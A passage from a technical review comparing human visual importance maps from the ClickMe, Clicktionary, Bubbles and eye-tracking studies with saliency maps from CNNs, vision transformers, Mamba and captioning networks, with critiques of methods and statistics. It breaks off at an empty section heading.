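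ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 are closely related, and neither Müller and colleagues nor Dawoud and colleagues set out to compare architectures. *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kashef Al-Ghetaa, 2024), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, compared seven networks and ten explanation methods. Each pairing of a network and a method ranked the pixels in the same 50 photographs, and the masked versions showed only the top 15 percent. One hundred people saw masked photographs for a tenth of a second each and then chose which of two objects had been in them.

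The thesis contains no regions chosen by people. It compares instead which masked photographs people and networks find difficult. For a photograph of class $t$, the network's score is its average preference for $t$ over each of the nine other classes $d$:

$$B=\frac19\sum_{d\neq t}\frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(d)} .$$

If the network gives "elephant" a probability of 0.6 and "bear" 0.2, its preference for "elephant" in that pair is 0.75. Kashef Al-Ghetaa computed a similar score from people's answers and correlated the two scores across the 50 photographs. VGG-16 with SmoothGrad matched people most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.45, which was near the human ceiling. ResNet-50 came second, and Kashef Al-Ghetaa suggests that deep layering may explain why both did well.

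The data are too limited to support that explanation. With 50 photographs, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.65, and selecting the best of 70 pairings inflates its apparent performance. Changing the network also changed the pictures people saw, so VGG-16 may have scored highest because of its masks or because of how it classified them. The grey background was another weakness, since the outline of the visible area alone could reveal the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a design that deals with this by filling the hidden area with scrambled texture and moving the visible region to the centre of the image. Kashef Al-Ghetaa tried scrambled backgrounds on two networks and found the same general pattern with less noise, but could not afford to repeat the human experiment.

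*MAPS* (Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to 11 networks and 12 explanation methods and added image regions derived from human performance. It used the Bubbles technique, which shows people a photograph through 20 small openings in random places and gives higher scores to areas that were visible when they answered correctly. This avoids asking people which areas they think they need, but it took about 36,000 trials for 40 photographs.

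Muzellec and colleagues measured people's accuracy on altered photographs and its consistency, defined as the correlation across photographs between accuracy on the altered version and accuracy on the original. When they cut out the whole object and removed the background, people were right 93 percent of the time, but consistency was only 0.38. With one size of Bubbles region, accuracy fell to 83 percent and consistency rose to 0.56. Removing the background can make a hard photograph easy, for example when a bird is hard to spot among leaves. The object alone is therefore enough for people to recognize it, too, but it does not account for how they see the original photograph.

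For the explanation masks, Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, because its results on the original photographs were most like people's. They paired it with SmoothGrad, which had done best in comparisons between networks. The 56 participants were at least 84 percent accurate with these masks, even when only 5 percent of the pixels were visible, and were more accurate than with the Bubbles regions. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the masks capture people's visual strategies. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the masks are sufficient for recognition, because the masks' advantage in consistency over Bubbles was not significant (p = 0.07), and at one mask size consistency fell to 0.40, about the same as for the cut-out objects.

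SmoothGrad performed best in both York studies, which gives the method some support. The result for VGG-16 remains untested, because Muzellec and colleagues showed people only the masks from ConvNeXt. Their 11 networks included vision transformers, so comparing architectures would mostly require more participants.

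## Human importance maps compared with many networks

Researchers can collect human importance maps once and compare them with the saliency maps of any number of networks, whereas a recognition experiment needs new participants for every network it tests. The largest comparisons use clicks from ClickMe, an online game developed from a smaller one called Clicktionary.

### How the games turn clicks into maps

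*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes Clicktionary, a game that paired strangers as a teacher and a student. The teacher saw a photograph and painted over the parts that seemed most useful for recognising the object. The brush left a trail of squares 18 pixels wide, called bubbles, and the student saw only the parts of the photograph under them, on an otherwise blank screen. The student typed guesses until one was right. Fewer bubbles meant a better score, and the players swapped roles after every picture.

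Two rules made the maps more precise than Peekaboom's. Once the teacher started, new bubbles kept appearing under the cursor until the student recognised the object, so a poor starting point put the pair at a disadvantage. Each bubble also had to fall close to the one before, which stopped teachers from scattering bubbles across the picture. Linsley and colleagues made a human importance map by averaging the number of bubbles at each pixel over all teacher-student pairs.

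People agreed well with each other. In experiments with 46 and 14 players, the maps from two random halves of the players had Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.79. VGG16's maps agreed far less with the human maps, and how much they agreed depended on the explanation method. Relevance propagation reached a correlation of 0.33, while a sensitivity analysis, from the family that includes input gradients and occlusion, reached 0.03. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, requires retraining the end of the network. It reached only 0.10 and 0.06 in the two experiments, even at the training stage that best matched the human maps.

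Linsley and colleagues conclude that people and networks use different visual strategies. That may be right, but relevance propagation and the sensitivity analysis explained the same VGG16, so the gap of 0.30 between them comes from the methods.

Clicktionary only covered a few hundred photographs, because it needed two players at the same time. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced ClickMe, which replaces the student player with a network. A single player paints over a photograph while the network tries to classify a version that shows only the painted parts. The round ends when the correct class is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earn points for the time left. The network failed in about half of the rounds, but the dataset includes maps from those rounds too.

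In eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, an average of only 2.4 per photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures used to train most image classifiers. Players mostly marked the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the fronts of vehicles. Blurred maps of the same photograph by two players had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. The 0.18 works like a centre-bias baseline, since maps of unrelated pictures have little in common except where the object tends to be.

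The painted regions are enough for people to recognise an object. In one test, 120 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. Those who saw the regions ranked highest in ClickMe reached their best accuracy with 6 percent of the pixels visible. Those who saw regions that had attracted attention during free viewing needed the whole picture to reach their best accuracy.

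### Whether the network partner shaped the maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reports that ClickMe used VGG16 as its network. Players score points when VGG16 succeeds, so they might learn to paint what works for VGG16 rather than what they find informative.

*Learning what and where to attend* gives several reasons to doubt that ClickMe players learned to suit their clicks to VGG16. Players saw 380 photographs on average, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so they had little chance to learn what works for each class. They also didn't know how the game showed their clicks to the network. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.64 percent of the first half of their rounds and 53.61 percent of the second half, so they did not get better at helping VGG16. For ten photographs used in both games, ClickMe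 and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, close to the 0.55 correlation between maps from two separate Clicktionary experiments.

Ten photographs are a small sample, but together these checks are good evidence that players did not learn which parts of an image VGG16 responds to. VGG16 could still affect the maps without any learning, because it determines when a round ends. If it recognises a dog from its face after two seconds, the player never paints the paws. This could give VGG16 and similar networks an advantage in later comparisons.

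### Three architectures and 50 segments

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (2019), Zhang, Singh and colleagues divided each of 300 ImageNet photographs into 50 segments, called superpixels. Five workers per photograph clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important, and the researchers merged the five lists into one ranking. They also ranked the same segments by their importance to VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2, which had all classified every photograph correctly.

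For the networks' rankings they used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The Shapley value of a segment is the average change in the class score when that segment is added, over all the orders in which the $n$ segments could appear:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big[S_c\big(x_{B_i(o)\cup\{i\}}\big)-S_c\big(x_{B_i(o)}\big)\Big],$$

where $B_i(o)$ contains the segments that come before segment $i$ in order $o$. Suppose that a horse's head alone raises the score by 6, its legs alone by 4, and both together by 7. The head adds 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. The legs add 4 or 1, so theirs is 2.5. Occlusion would give the head 3 and the legs 1, because each can partly replace the other. In practice, SHAP approximates these values, since 50 segments have far too many orders to try.

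A second experiment used 309 new workers. They saw one segment at a time, ordered either by people or by one of the networks, and tried to name the object.

| Ranking | Top five segments that people also chose | Rank correlation with people | Photographs recognised within five segments | Photographs recognised in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 89% | 0.31 | 21 | 236 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 87% | 0.30 | 62 | 222 |
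| VGG19 | 43% | 0.01 | 16 | 244 |
| People | | | 33 | 217 |

The two agreement columns are for photographs that workers found easy to recognise, but the difficult ones showed the same pattern. People chose about 18 of the 50 segments, so five random segments would score roughly 36 percent, and VGG19 scored only slightly higher. The other two networks mostly picked segments that people had also chosen, but ranked them quite differently.

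VGG19 may rely on different parts of the picture than people do, or SHAP may work badly on it. Zhang and colleagues used only SHAP, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They suggest that networks whose importance maps are closer to people's also generalise better, since VGG19 was the least accurate of the three, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

Müller and colleagues cited this experiment as a case where an explanation method chose better regions than people did. In the early rounds, this was true for only one network. After five segments, workers had recognised nearly twice as many photographs with the order from Inception-ResNet-V2 as with the people's order, while the orders from Inception-V3 and VGG19 did worse than the people's. Inception-V3 agreed with people as well as Inception-ResNet-V2 did, yet its segments led to a third as many early recognitions.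 Agreement with human choices is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a map helps someone recognise an object.

VGG19's high total may simply reflect how the segments were ranked. SHAP scored nearly every segment for VGG19 but only some for the other two networks, and Zhang and colleagues put the unscored segments in random order.

### Eighty-four networks and one explanation method

Fel and colleagues compared ClickMe maps with 84 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained to withstand noise or deliberate attacks. They used input gradients for all of them, because gradients are quick to compute and have no settings to adjust for each network. For each of $n$ photographs, they computed the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the gradient map $P_i$ and the average human map $Q_i$. They then divided the mean by the human ceiling, the correlation of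 0.66 between random halves of the players:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{0.66}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(P_i,Q_i).$$

DenseNet121 had the highest score, at 38 percent of the ceiling, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.25. Fel and colleagues also tested a centre-bias baseline that used the average of all ClickMe maps as the prediction for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that matched what people marked better than this baseline did.

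Part of the gap between 38 and 100 percent may come from the measure. Most of a human map is blank, and Spearman correlation treats the blank cells as tied. A gradient map has almost no ties, since it assigns some small value even to empty sky. Suppose that a gradient map contained the same information as a second group of people, but had arbitrary small values where the people's map was blank. If the blank cells make up a share $u$ of the map, this multiplies the correlation by

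$$\sqrt{1-u^3}.$$

If 80 percent of the map is blank, the factor is 0.70, so this gradient map would score 70 percent of the ceiling. The actual reduction depends on how much of the ClickMe maps stays blank after averaging and any blurring. Because this effect applies to all gradient maps, it does not explain why some networks scored higher than others.

The most discussed result is the trade-off between accuracy and agreement. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, classifying 85.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its agreement was 22 percent. BagNet33 classifies a photograph from small patches and gets 63 percent right. It had the same agreement as ConvNeXt, so accuracy alone does not determine agreement. The trade-off describes the best agreement that existing networks reach at each level of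 accuracy, and these networks also differ in architecture, size and training data.

Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may gain accuracy by using shortcuts in ImageNet, such as typical backgrounds. The human maps contain little background because players marked parts of the object, such as the blade of a shovel. But Zhang and colleagues point out that people may use more context than they realise when they select important segments. If so, a network that relies on the same context as people would still disagree with their maps.

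### Noisy gradients as an explanation for the trade-off

Fel and colleagues used only one explanation method, so ConvNeXt's low score could also be because its architecture adds more noise to the gradients than DenseNet121's does.

To check this, Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps shrunk by factors of 4 and 16, and the trade-off remained. At a factor of 16, a map of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 by 14 cells. If each cell averages the 256 pixels it covers, independent noise falls to a sixteenth of its original size. Pixel-level speckle is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the trade-off.

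Shrinking a saliency map averages neighbouring pixels, which does not fix errors that cover larger areas. For example, it won't help if gradients are small for important features more often in ConvNeXt than in DenseNet121 because the scores have levelled off.

Fel and colleagues avoided these problems with a test that needs no saliency maps from the networks. They converted 200 Clicktionary photographs to greyscale and revealed between 1 and 100 percent of the pixels that people had marked, against a scrambled background. They showed these pictures to 199 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal, and gave the networks the same task. They then compared how quickly people and networks became more accurate as more of the picture was visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less similar to people, and the most similar network was BagNet33.

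The scrambled backgrounds are a weakness of the test, because some networks may handle unfamiliar pictures better than others. The test also measures something different from the gradient maps. Networks that did well on the test tended to agree with ClickMe maps (a correlation of 0.51 across networks), but the relationship with Clicktionary maps was weak and not significant (0.21).

The trade-off also appeared in comparisons of the gradient maps with Clicktionary maps. Clicktionary's student was a person, so VGG16's role in ClickMe can't explain the trade-off.

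### The neural harmonizer

A network's architecture does not fix how well it agrees with people if training can make its maps more human-like. *Learning what and where to attend* had already tried this by adding an attention module to ResNet-50 and training the module on ClickMe maps. The module's agreement rose from 64 to 89 percent of the ceiling, and the network made fewer classification errors. Training the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same maps lowered their agreement from 44 to 31 percent, so the effect depends on which part of the network is trained on the human maps.

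Fel and colleagues instead trained the input gradient itself, which works for any network they can differentiate. They call the procedure the neural harmonizer. It adds a comparison with human maps to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(D_i(P)\big)^{+}-z\big(D_i(Q)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_k\theta_k^2 .$$

The first term compares the gradient map $P$ with the human map $Q$. The function $D_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes. Clicks are imprecise, so an exact pixel-by-pixel match would be too strict, but a network can still learn that the important region is around the dog's face. The function $z$ subtracts each map's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only areas above the average count.

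For example, a human map with four cells, (0, 0, 4, 0), becomes (0, 0, 1.73, 0) after these steps. A gradient map of (0, 0, 3, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1.63, 0), which is 0.10 away from the human map. A gradient map of (0, 0, 0, 4) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73), which is 2.45 away. Training would barely change the first gradient map but would strongly push the second towards the third cell.

The second term, $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$, is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta_k$ small, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. For photographs without a ClickMe map, Fel and colleagues left out the first term.

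Harmonizing VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT) considerably increased the agreement of all four with human importance maps. The ViT's agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent of the ceiling, a much larger difference than the 16-point gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt. Accuracy rose by 4 percent for the ViT and also improved for VGG16 and ResNet50, but barely improved for EfficientNetB0.

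Some of the ViT's improvement in accuracy might come from the new training schedule. Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 on this schedule without human maps and found that both networks matched but did not exceed their published accuracy. They report no such check for the ViT.

### Attention rollout from the same transformers

The harmonized ViT's score of 72.6 percent on this measure is also less impressive than it looks, because the network was trained directly to score well on it. Fel and colleagues tested it on new photographs, but a network might learn to have human-like gradients without relying on the same evidence as people.

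They therefore also computed attention rollout for both versions of the ViT. Harmonizing barely changed the correlation between rollout maps and ClickMe maps, which was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one.

The ordinary ViT's rollout maps score 0.393. If that is already a share of the human ceiling, they match people about as well as DenseNet121's gradient maps, the best of the 84. If it is a raw correlation, it amounts to 60 percent of the ceiling. Depending on the explanation method, the same transformer therefore looks either quite unlike people or more like them than any unharmonized network in the study. Rollout is not necessarily the better method, because its maps do not depend on the class.

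Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonizing changes how a ViT uses information to reach a decision, but not how it allocates attention. Harmonizing may instead have mainly changed the gradients. The animal test supports Fel and colleagues, because the harmonized ViT became more like people on it even though the training loss did not include that test. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) also reports that harmonized networks are better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. So harmonizing evidently changed more than the appearance of the maps, but the rise from 28.7 to 72.6 percent probably exaggerates how much more human-like the ViT's use of evidence became.

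### Newer networks and other training objectives

Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison by using TIMM, a public library with hundreds of networks from the past decade, and comparing ClickMe maps with smoothed gradients. The best match was a ResNet50 with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Its maps explained about half the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one, so the trade-off also appears in newer models.

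They then looked for design choices that could explain the differences, including the type of architecture, the number of layers and the training data. Agreement was related to the training data and training routine among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. A switch from convolution to self-attention is therefore not an obvious cause of the decline, although the lack of significant results does not rule out an effect of architecture.

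Linsley and colleagues split the networks into two groups at the ResNet50 with the highest agreement, so every more accurate network had to have lower agreement. The existence of a peak is therefore not informative, though the steepness of the drop after it is.

The winning ResNet50's adversarial training also matters. *Sparks of Explainability* links robustness to human-like explanations, especially in networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. This limit keeps gradients small and could make them less erratic. The ResNet50 may rely on evidence more like what humans use, or its gradients may just show more accurately which evidence it uses.

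Networks in a public library differ in many ways at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture, size and training data the same and changed only the training objective. Their networks were Wide ResNets, a convolutional design. Ordinary training is discriminative, meaning that it teaches a network to tell classes apart. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur at all. Both can use the same class scores $S_k(x)$:

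$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}},\qquad p(x)\propto\sum_k e^{S_k(x)} .$$

Suppose a network gives one picture scores of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and another picture scores of 1 and −1. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the network gives "cat" a probability of 88 percent for each. But the sum of the exponentiated scores is about 55 times as large for the first picture, so the network assigns that image a much higher likelihood. Generative training depends on this sum, which discriminative training ignores.

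Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks with different mixtures of the two objectives, maximising

$$\alpha\,r\,\log p(x)+(1-\alpha)\log p(c\mid x)$$

on average over the training images. The factor $r$ keeps the two parts at a similar strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. Agreement with ClickMe maps, again divided by the human ceiling, was highest for a mixture. Five other comparisons with people, including judgements of how glossy a surface looks, also favoured mixtures.

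Purely generative training never uses the class labels, so it unsurprisingly did not give the best maps for recognising objects. The comparison with purely discriminative training is more informative, since nearly all the networks in the earlier studies learned mainly to tell classes apart. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on compressed codes from another network instead of raw pixels, so their scores may not be comparable with those of Fel and colleagues. Even so, changing the training objective changed agreement while the architecture stayed the same, as harmonizing had done. A difference in agreement between published transformers and convolutional networks could therefore easily come from training.

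### Predicting human maps instead of collecting them

ClickMe maps exist only for ImageNet photographs, and collecting maps for other pictures takes time and money. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce both with the Human Saliency Imitator, a network that predicts a human map from a photograph and a class label.

Yang and colleagues got their human data from eye tracking rather than clicks. Sixty-two people looked at 160 photographs and typed explanations of why the label fitted each one. The researchers used the fixations of participants who had looked around more widely, because they tended to write better explanations.

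The imitator builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and measures how well each cell matches the label. A second part of the imitator combines these scores with other image features to produce the map. Because 160 photographs are too few to train the imitator from scratch, Yang and colleagues first trained it on SALICON, which has 10,000 training pictures with attention data from free viewing. They made those data specific to a label by keeping only the fixations inside the outline of the labelled object.

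On photographs held out from training, the predicted maps had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the human ones. Without the final training on the 160 photographs, the correlation was 0.73. A version of the model that ignored the label reached 0.875, so the label added very little. This makes sense for pictures with one obvious object, but it doesn't show whether the full model would mark the right object in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Yang and colleagues report no centre-bias baseline, although they note that the predicted maps tend to favour the middle of the picture.

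Yang and colleagues then predicted maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and compared them with three explanation methods on ResNet-50. RISE, which covers random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores, came closest. Its average error per pixel was 0.44, compared with 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.89 for guided backpropagation. Unlike a correlation, this error depends on the brightness and contrast of the maps. If all maps ran from 0 to 1, an error of 0.89 would mean near-total disagreement at almost every pixel, so they probably used another scale. A different scale could change the ranking.

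Yang and colleagues also used the imitator far outside its training data. The 160 photographs covered only 20 classes, and the held-out ones always came from classes in the training data. The team had no human maps for the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so they could only judge those predictions by eye. Collecting human maps for a few hundred of the ImageNet photographs would show whether the imitator can replace people on such images.

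## Eye-tracking comparisons of people and networks

Eye tracking can provide human data for images that ClickMe doesn't cover, such as X-rays. People's theories about what matters also affect where they look less than where they click.

Stefani and colleagues used existing eye-tracking data to compare ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and Vision Mamba. The people in the three datasets had different tasks:

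- Birds: 25 people with no special knowledge of birds compared photographs of two similar species. They then had three seconds to classify another photograph of one of the two.
- X-rays: One radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia, heart failure or neither.
- Faces: 20 people looked freely at 120 happy, sad or neutral faces, for three seconds each.

The networks were trained to predict the species, diagnosis or emotion without the gaze data. Each saliency map explains the network's predicted class. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon similarity and then the Pearson correlation between these maps and the fixation maps.

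| Network and method | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ResNet50, Score-CAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| ResNet50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ViT-Base, ViTLRP | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| ViT-Base with frozen backbone, ViTLRP | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

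On birds and faces, ResNet50 matched human gaze best and Mamba barely matched it. On X-rays, Mamba had the highest similarity, but ResNet50 with Score-CAM had the highest correlation.

Stefani and colleagues report neither a centre-bias baseline nor a human ceiling, so their correlation of 0.74 on birds is hard to judge. A ceiling for the X-rays would require a second radiologist.

People and a network can focus on different parts of a face even when their maps correlate highly. People looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while ResNet50's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The correlation was still 0.68, probably because both maps are bright on the face and dark elsewhere. The viewers also had no reason to judge the emotion, which was ResNet50's only task.

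The Jensen-Shannon scores seem to use a different formula from the one printed in the paper. Under the printed formula, this similarity must be at least halfway between the chi-square similarity and 1. Mamba's chi-square similarity on X-rays was 0.87, so its Jensen-Shannon similarity should be at least 0.93, but the paper reports 0.82. The reported values fit one minus the square root of the divergence, computed with natural logarithms. Both formulas rank maps the same way against a given fixation map, but their scores are not comparable.

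### Changing the method or the network

On X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised ResNet50's similarity from 0.55 to 0.74 and its correlation from 0.15 to 0.35. Switching from ResNet50 with Grad-CAM to ViT-Base made less difference, with a similarity of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.16. Judging by correlation, ResNet50 therefore appears to match the radiologist about as well as ViT-Base if its explanations come from Grad-CAM, but much better if they come from Score-CAM.

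The choice between Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM mattered less on birds, where ResNet50 beat ViT-Base with all three. All three add up the same 14 by 14 feature maps, whereas ViTLRP uses different rules and a 28 by 28 grid. Stefani and colleagues used each method on only one family of networks, so ResNet50's lead could come from convolution, from the methods or from the smoothness of a coarse map.

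In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) compared seven explanation methods on one transformer architecture with the gaze of people identifying the architectural style of buildings in Mexico, and found that agreement varied with the method. Grad-CAM had the lowest Pearson correlation, at 0.39. Attention rollout reached 0.41, and a method that, like ViTLRP, multiplies gradients by relevance reached 0.45. Ayyar and colleagues' own method had the highest correlation, at 0.49. It follows each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) separately and keeps only weights well above that head's average.

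These methods differ by up to 0.10, which is not much less than the 0.14 gap between ResNet50 with Grad-CAM and ViT-Base on birds. Using Grad-CAM for both networks wouldn't have made the comparison fair either, because it did worst on the transformer.

### The Mamba result on X-rays

Mamba's X-ray maps had a chi-square similarity of 0.87 and a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that Mamba finds the right region but distributes the intensities within it differently from the radiologist. Alternatively, both maps may be so diffuse that they overlap almost everywhere.

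The two scores are enough to test these explanations. Suppose both maps put all their weight on the same region, which covers a share $s$ of the image. Within the region, their intensities are unrelated and have variance $c^2$ after scaling to an average of 1. Then the Pearson correlation over the whole image is

$$r=\frac{1-s}{1-s+c^2},$$

and the chi-square similarity is roughly $1-c^2$. A similarity of 0.87 means that $c^2$ is about 0.13. If the shared region covered half of the X-ray, the correlation would be about 0.8, because both maps would be bright inside the region and dark outside it. Even a region covering 90 percent of the image would give a correlation of about 0.44. To get below 0.05, the region would have to cover more than 99 percent.

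The correlation would be even lower if the two maps' intensities were opposed instead of unrelated. But even if Mamba's map were brightest exactly where the radiologist's was dimmest, the shared region would still have to cover about 94 percent of the image. The scores therefore fit two nearly flat maps much better than they fit a shared region of interest.

This is hard to reconcile with Stefani and colleagues' description of Mamba's X-ray maps as highly localised. A localised map could reach a similarity of 0.87 only if the radiologist's gaze were concentrated in the same place, and then the two would correlate strongly. It would also be surprising if a radiologist's gaze covered an X-ray almost evenly, including the corners. The maps used in the calculation may differ from those illustrated in the paper. Stefani and colleagues have published the saliency maps, so others could check how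 diffuse they are.

Mamba's score is also less stable than the others. Its similarity was 0.74 on the training X-rays and 0.82 on the test X-rays. Stefani and colleagues attribute this shift to numerical problems with MambaLRP. Mamba diagnosed only 64 percent of the test X-rays correctly, so more than a third of its test maps explain a wrong diagnosis.

### Freezing the backbone

Stefani and colleagues trained ViT-Base once in full and once with a frozen backbone (the part of the network that computes features). In the second case, training could change only the classification token and the final layer, which turns the features into a class. On X-rays, freezing raised the similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 and lowered accuracy from 81 to 74 percent.

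They suggest that pretrained features may give more meaningful explanations of medical images. The correlation doesn't support this, since it fell from 0.16 to −0.04. A map that becomes more diffuse would produce the same combination if the radiologist's fixation maps are also diffuse. Freezing lowered both measures on birds and faces.

The drop in accuracy on X-rays was only 8 of the 107 test images, so chance could explain part of it. Accuracy on faces fell much further, from 98 to 70 percent.

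Mamba's backbone was frozen too, so the frozen ViT-Base is a fairer comparison for it than the fully trained one. Both frozen networks had a fairly high similarity on X-rays but a correlation near zero. This apparent peculiarity of state-space models may therefore come partly from the training.

### Agreement between the networks

Stefani and colleagues also compared the networks' maps with each other, using Grad-CAM for ResNet50. The ResNet50 and ViT-Base maps correlated at 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces, but only 0.22 on X-rays. On birds, ViT-Base's maps matched ResNet50's more closely than they matched people's gaze. Mamba's maps correlated with those of either network at about 0.16 on birds and close to zero on the other images.

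They interpret this as evidence that Mamba uses a "fundamentally different visual logic". But only Mamba's maps came from MambaLRP, so the method could also explain the result. On faces, MambaLRP produced scattered dots, which would correlate poorly with a smooth patch even if Mamba relied on the same features. A deletion test on all three networks would help decide between these explanations.

Disagreement between two networks' maps was a poor guide to whether averaging their predictions would improve accuracy. Averaging should often correct mistakes if the networks use different evidence. On faces, ResNet50 and Mamba together were 99.3 percent accurate, compared with 96.3 and 97.2 percent on their own. But ResNet50 and ViT-Base, whose maps agreed well, reached almost the same accuracy together (99.1 percent). On birds, ResNet50 and Mamba together did worse than either one alone.

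### Networks that write captions

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) varied the encoder and decoder of image-captioning networks separately. The encoder turns a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. The decoder writes the caption one word at a time, giving each cell an attention weight before each word. The researchers paired each of two encoders, the convolutional ResNet-101 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM, which is an older design that carries a memory from word to word.

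All four networks had the same training data and settings. For the saliency maps, Christian and colleagues averaged the decoder's attention weights over all the words in a caption. A transformer decoder has 32 attention heads, so they used the one that best matched human gaze.

Forty-nine people looked at the same 200 photographs. In the "describe" task they described the scene, and in the "social" task they said what one person in the photograph was paying attention to. The table shows each network's average Spearman correlation with a participant's fixation map, as a percentage of the human ceiling, which is the average correlation between two participants. The ceiling was only 0.27 in the social task and 0.25 in the describe task. The last two columns show the results after removing what a centre-bias baseline explains.

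| Encoder and decoder | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT-B/16, LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| ResNet-101, transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT-B/16, transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Centre-bias baseline | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |

In the describe task, the centre-bias baseline beat all four networks. The lack of such a baseline in Stefani and colleagues' study is therefore more worrying, although their viewers had other tasks and the researchers compared maps averaged over people for birds and faces.

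Christian and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder both matter, but that the decoder matters more. The decoder explained 43 percent of the variance in agreement between participants' averages, compared with 9 percent for the encoder. The evidence for the decoder is good, because the LSTM decoder beat the transformer decoder with either encoder in both tasks. Its lead remained after removing the centre bias, although it was no longer significant in one of the four comparisons.

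The convolutional encoder's advantage is less certain. With an LSTM decoder and the centre bias removed, ResNet-101 led ViT-B/16 by only two points in the social task and trailed it by nine in the describe task. Blurring each network's maps by the amount that worked best for that network also reduced ResNet-101's lead with an LSTM to between one and two points. Much of the apparent difference between convolution and self-attention therefore seems to come from centre bias and smoothness.

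The LSTM maps were also diffuse, spreading attention over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 cells. People's fixations covered about 18 cells in the social task and 26 in the describe task. The transformer decoders' maps were in between, at 91 to 148 cells. Christian and colleagues warn that diffuse maps may have an advantage, because people look around a new picture before they know what to describe, and a diffuse map covers more of these early fixations.

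Spearman correlation limits this advantage because it uses only the order of the cells. Being flat does not raise a map's score, but a nearly flat map can still score well if its tiny differences put the cells in roughly the right order. The LSTM maps may therefore contain information about where people look, even though they are a poor model of how narrowly people focus. They changed less between the two tasks than human gaze did, while the transformer maps changed more.

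The decoders differ in size and depth as well as in type, and the study trained one copy of each combination. Training several copies of each, with decoders of equal size, would show how much of the difference comes from decoder type.

### Transformers trained without labels

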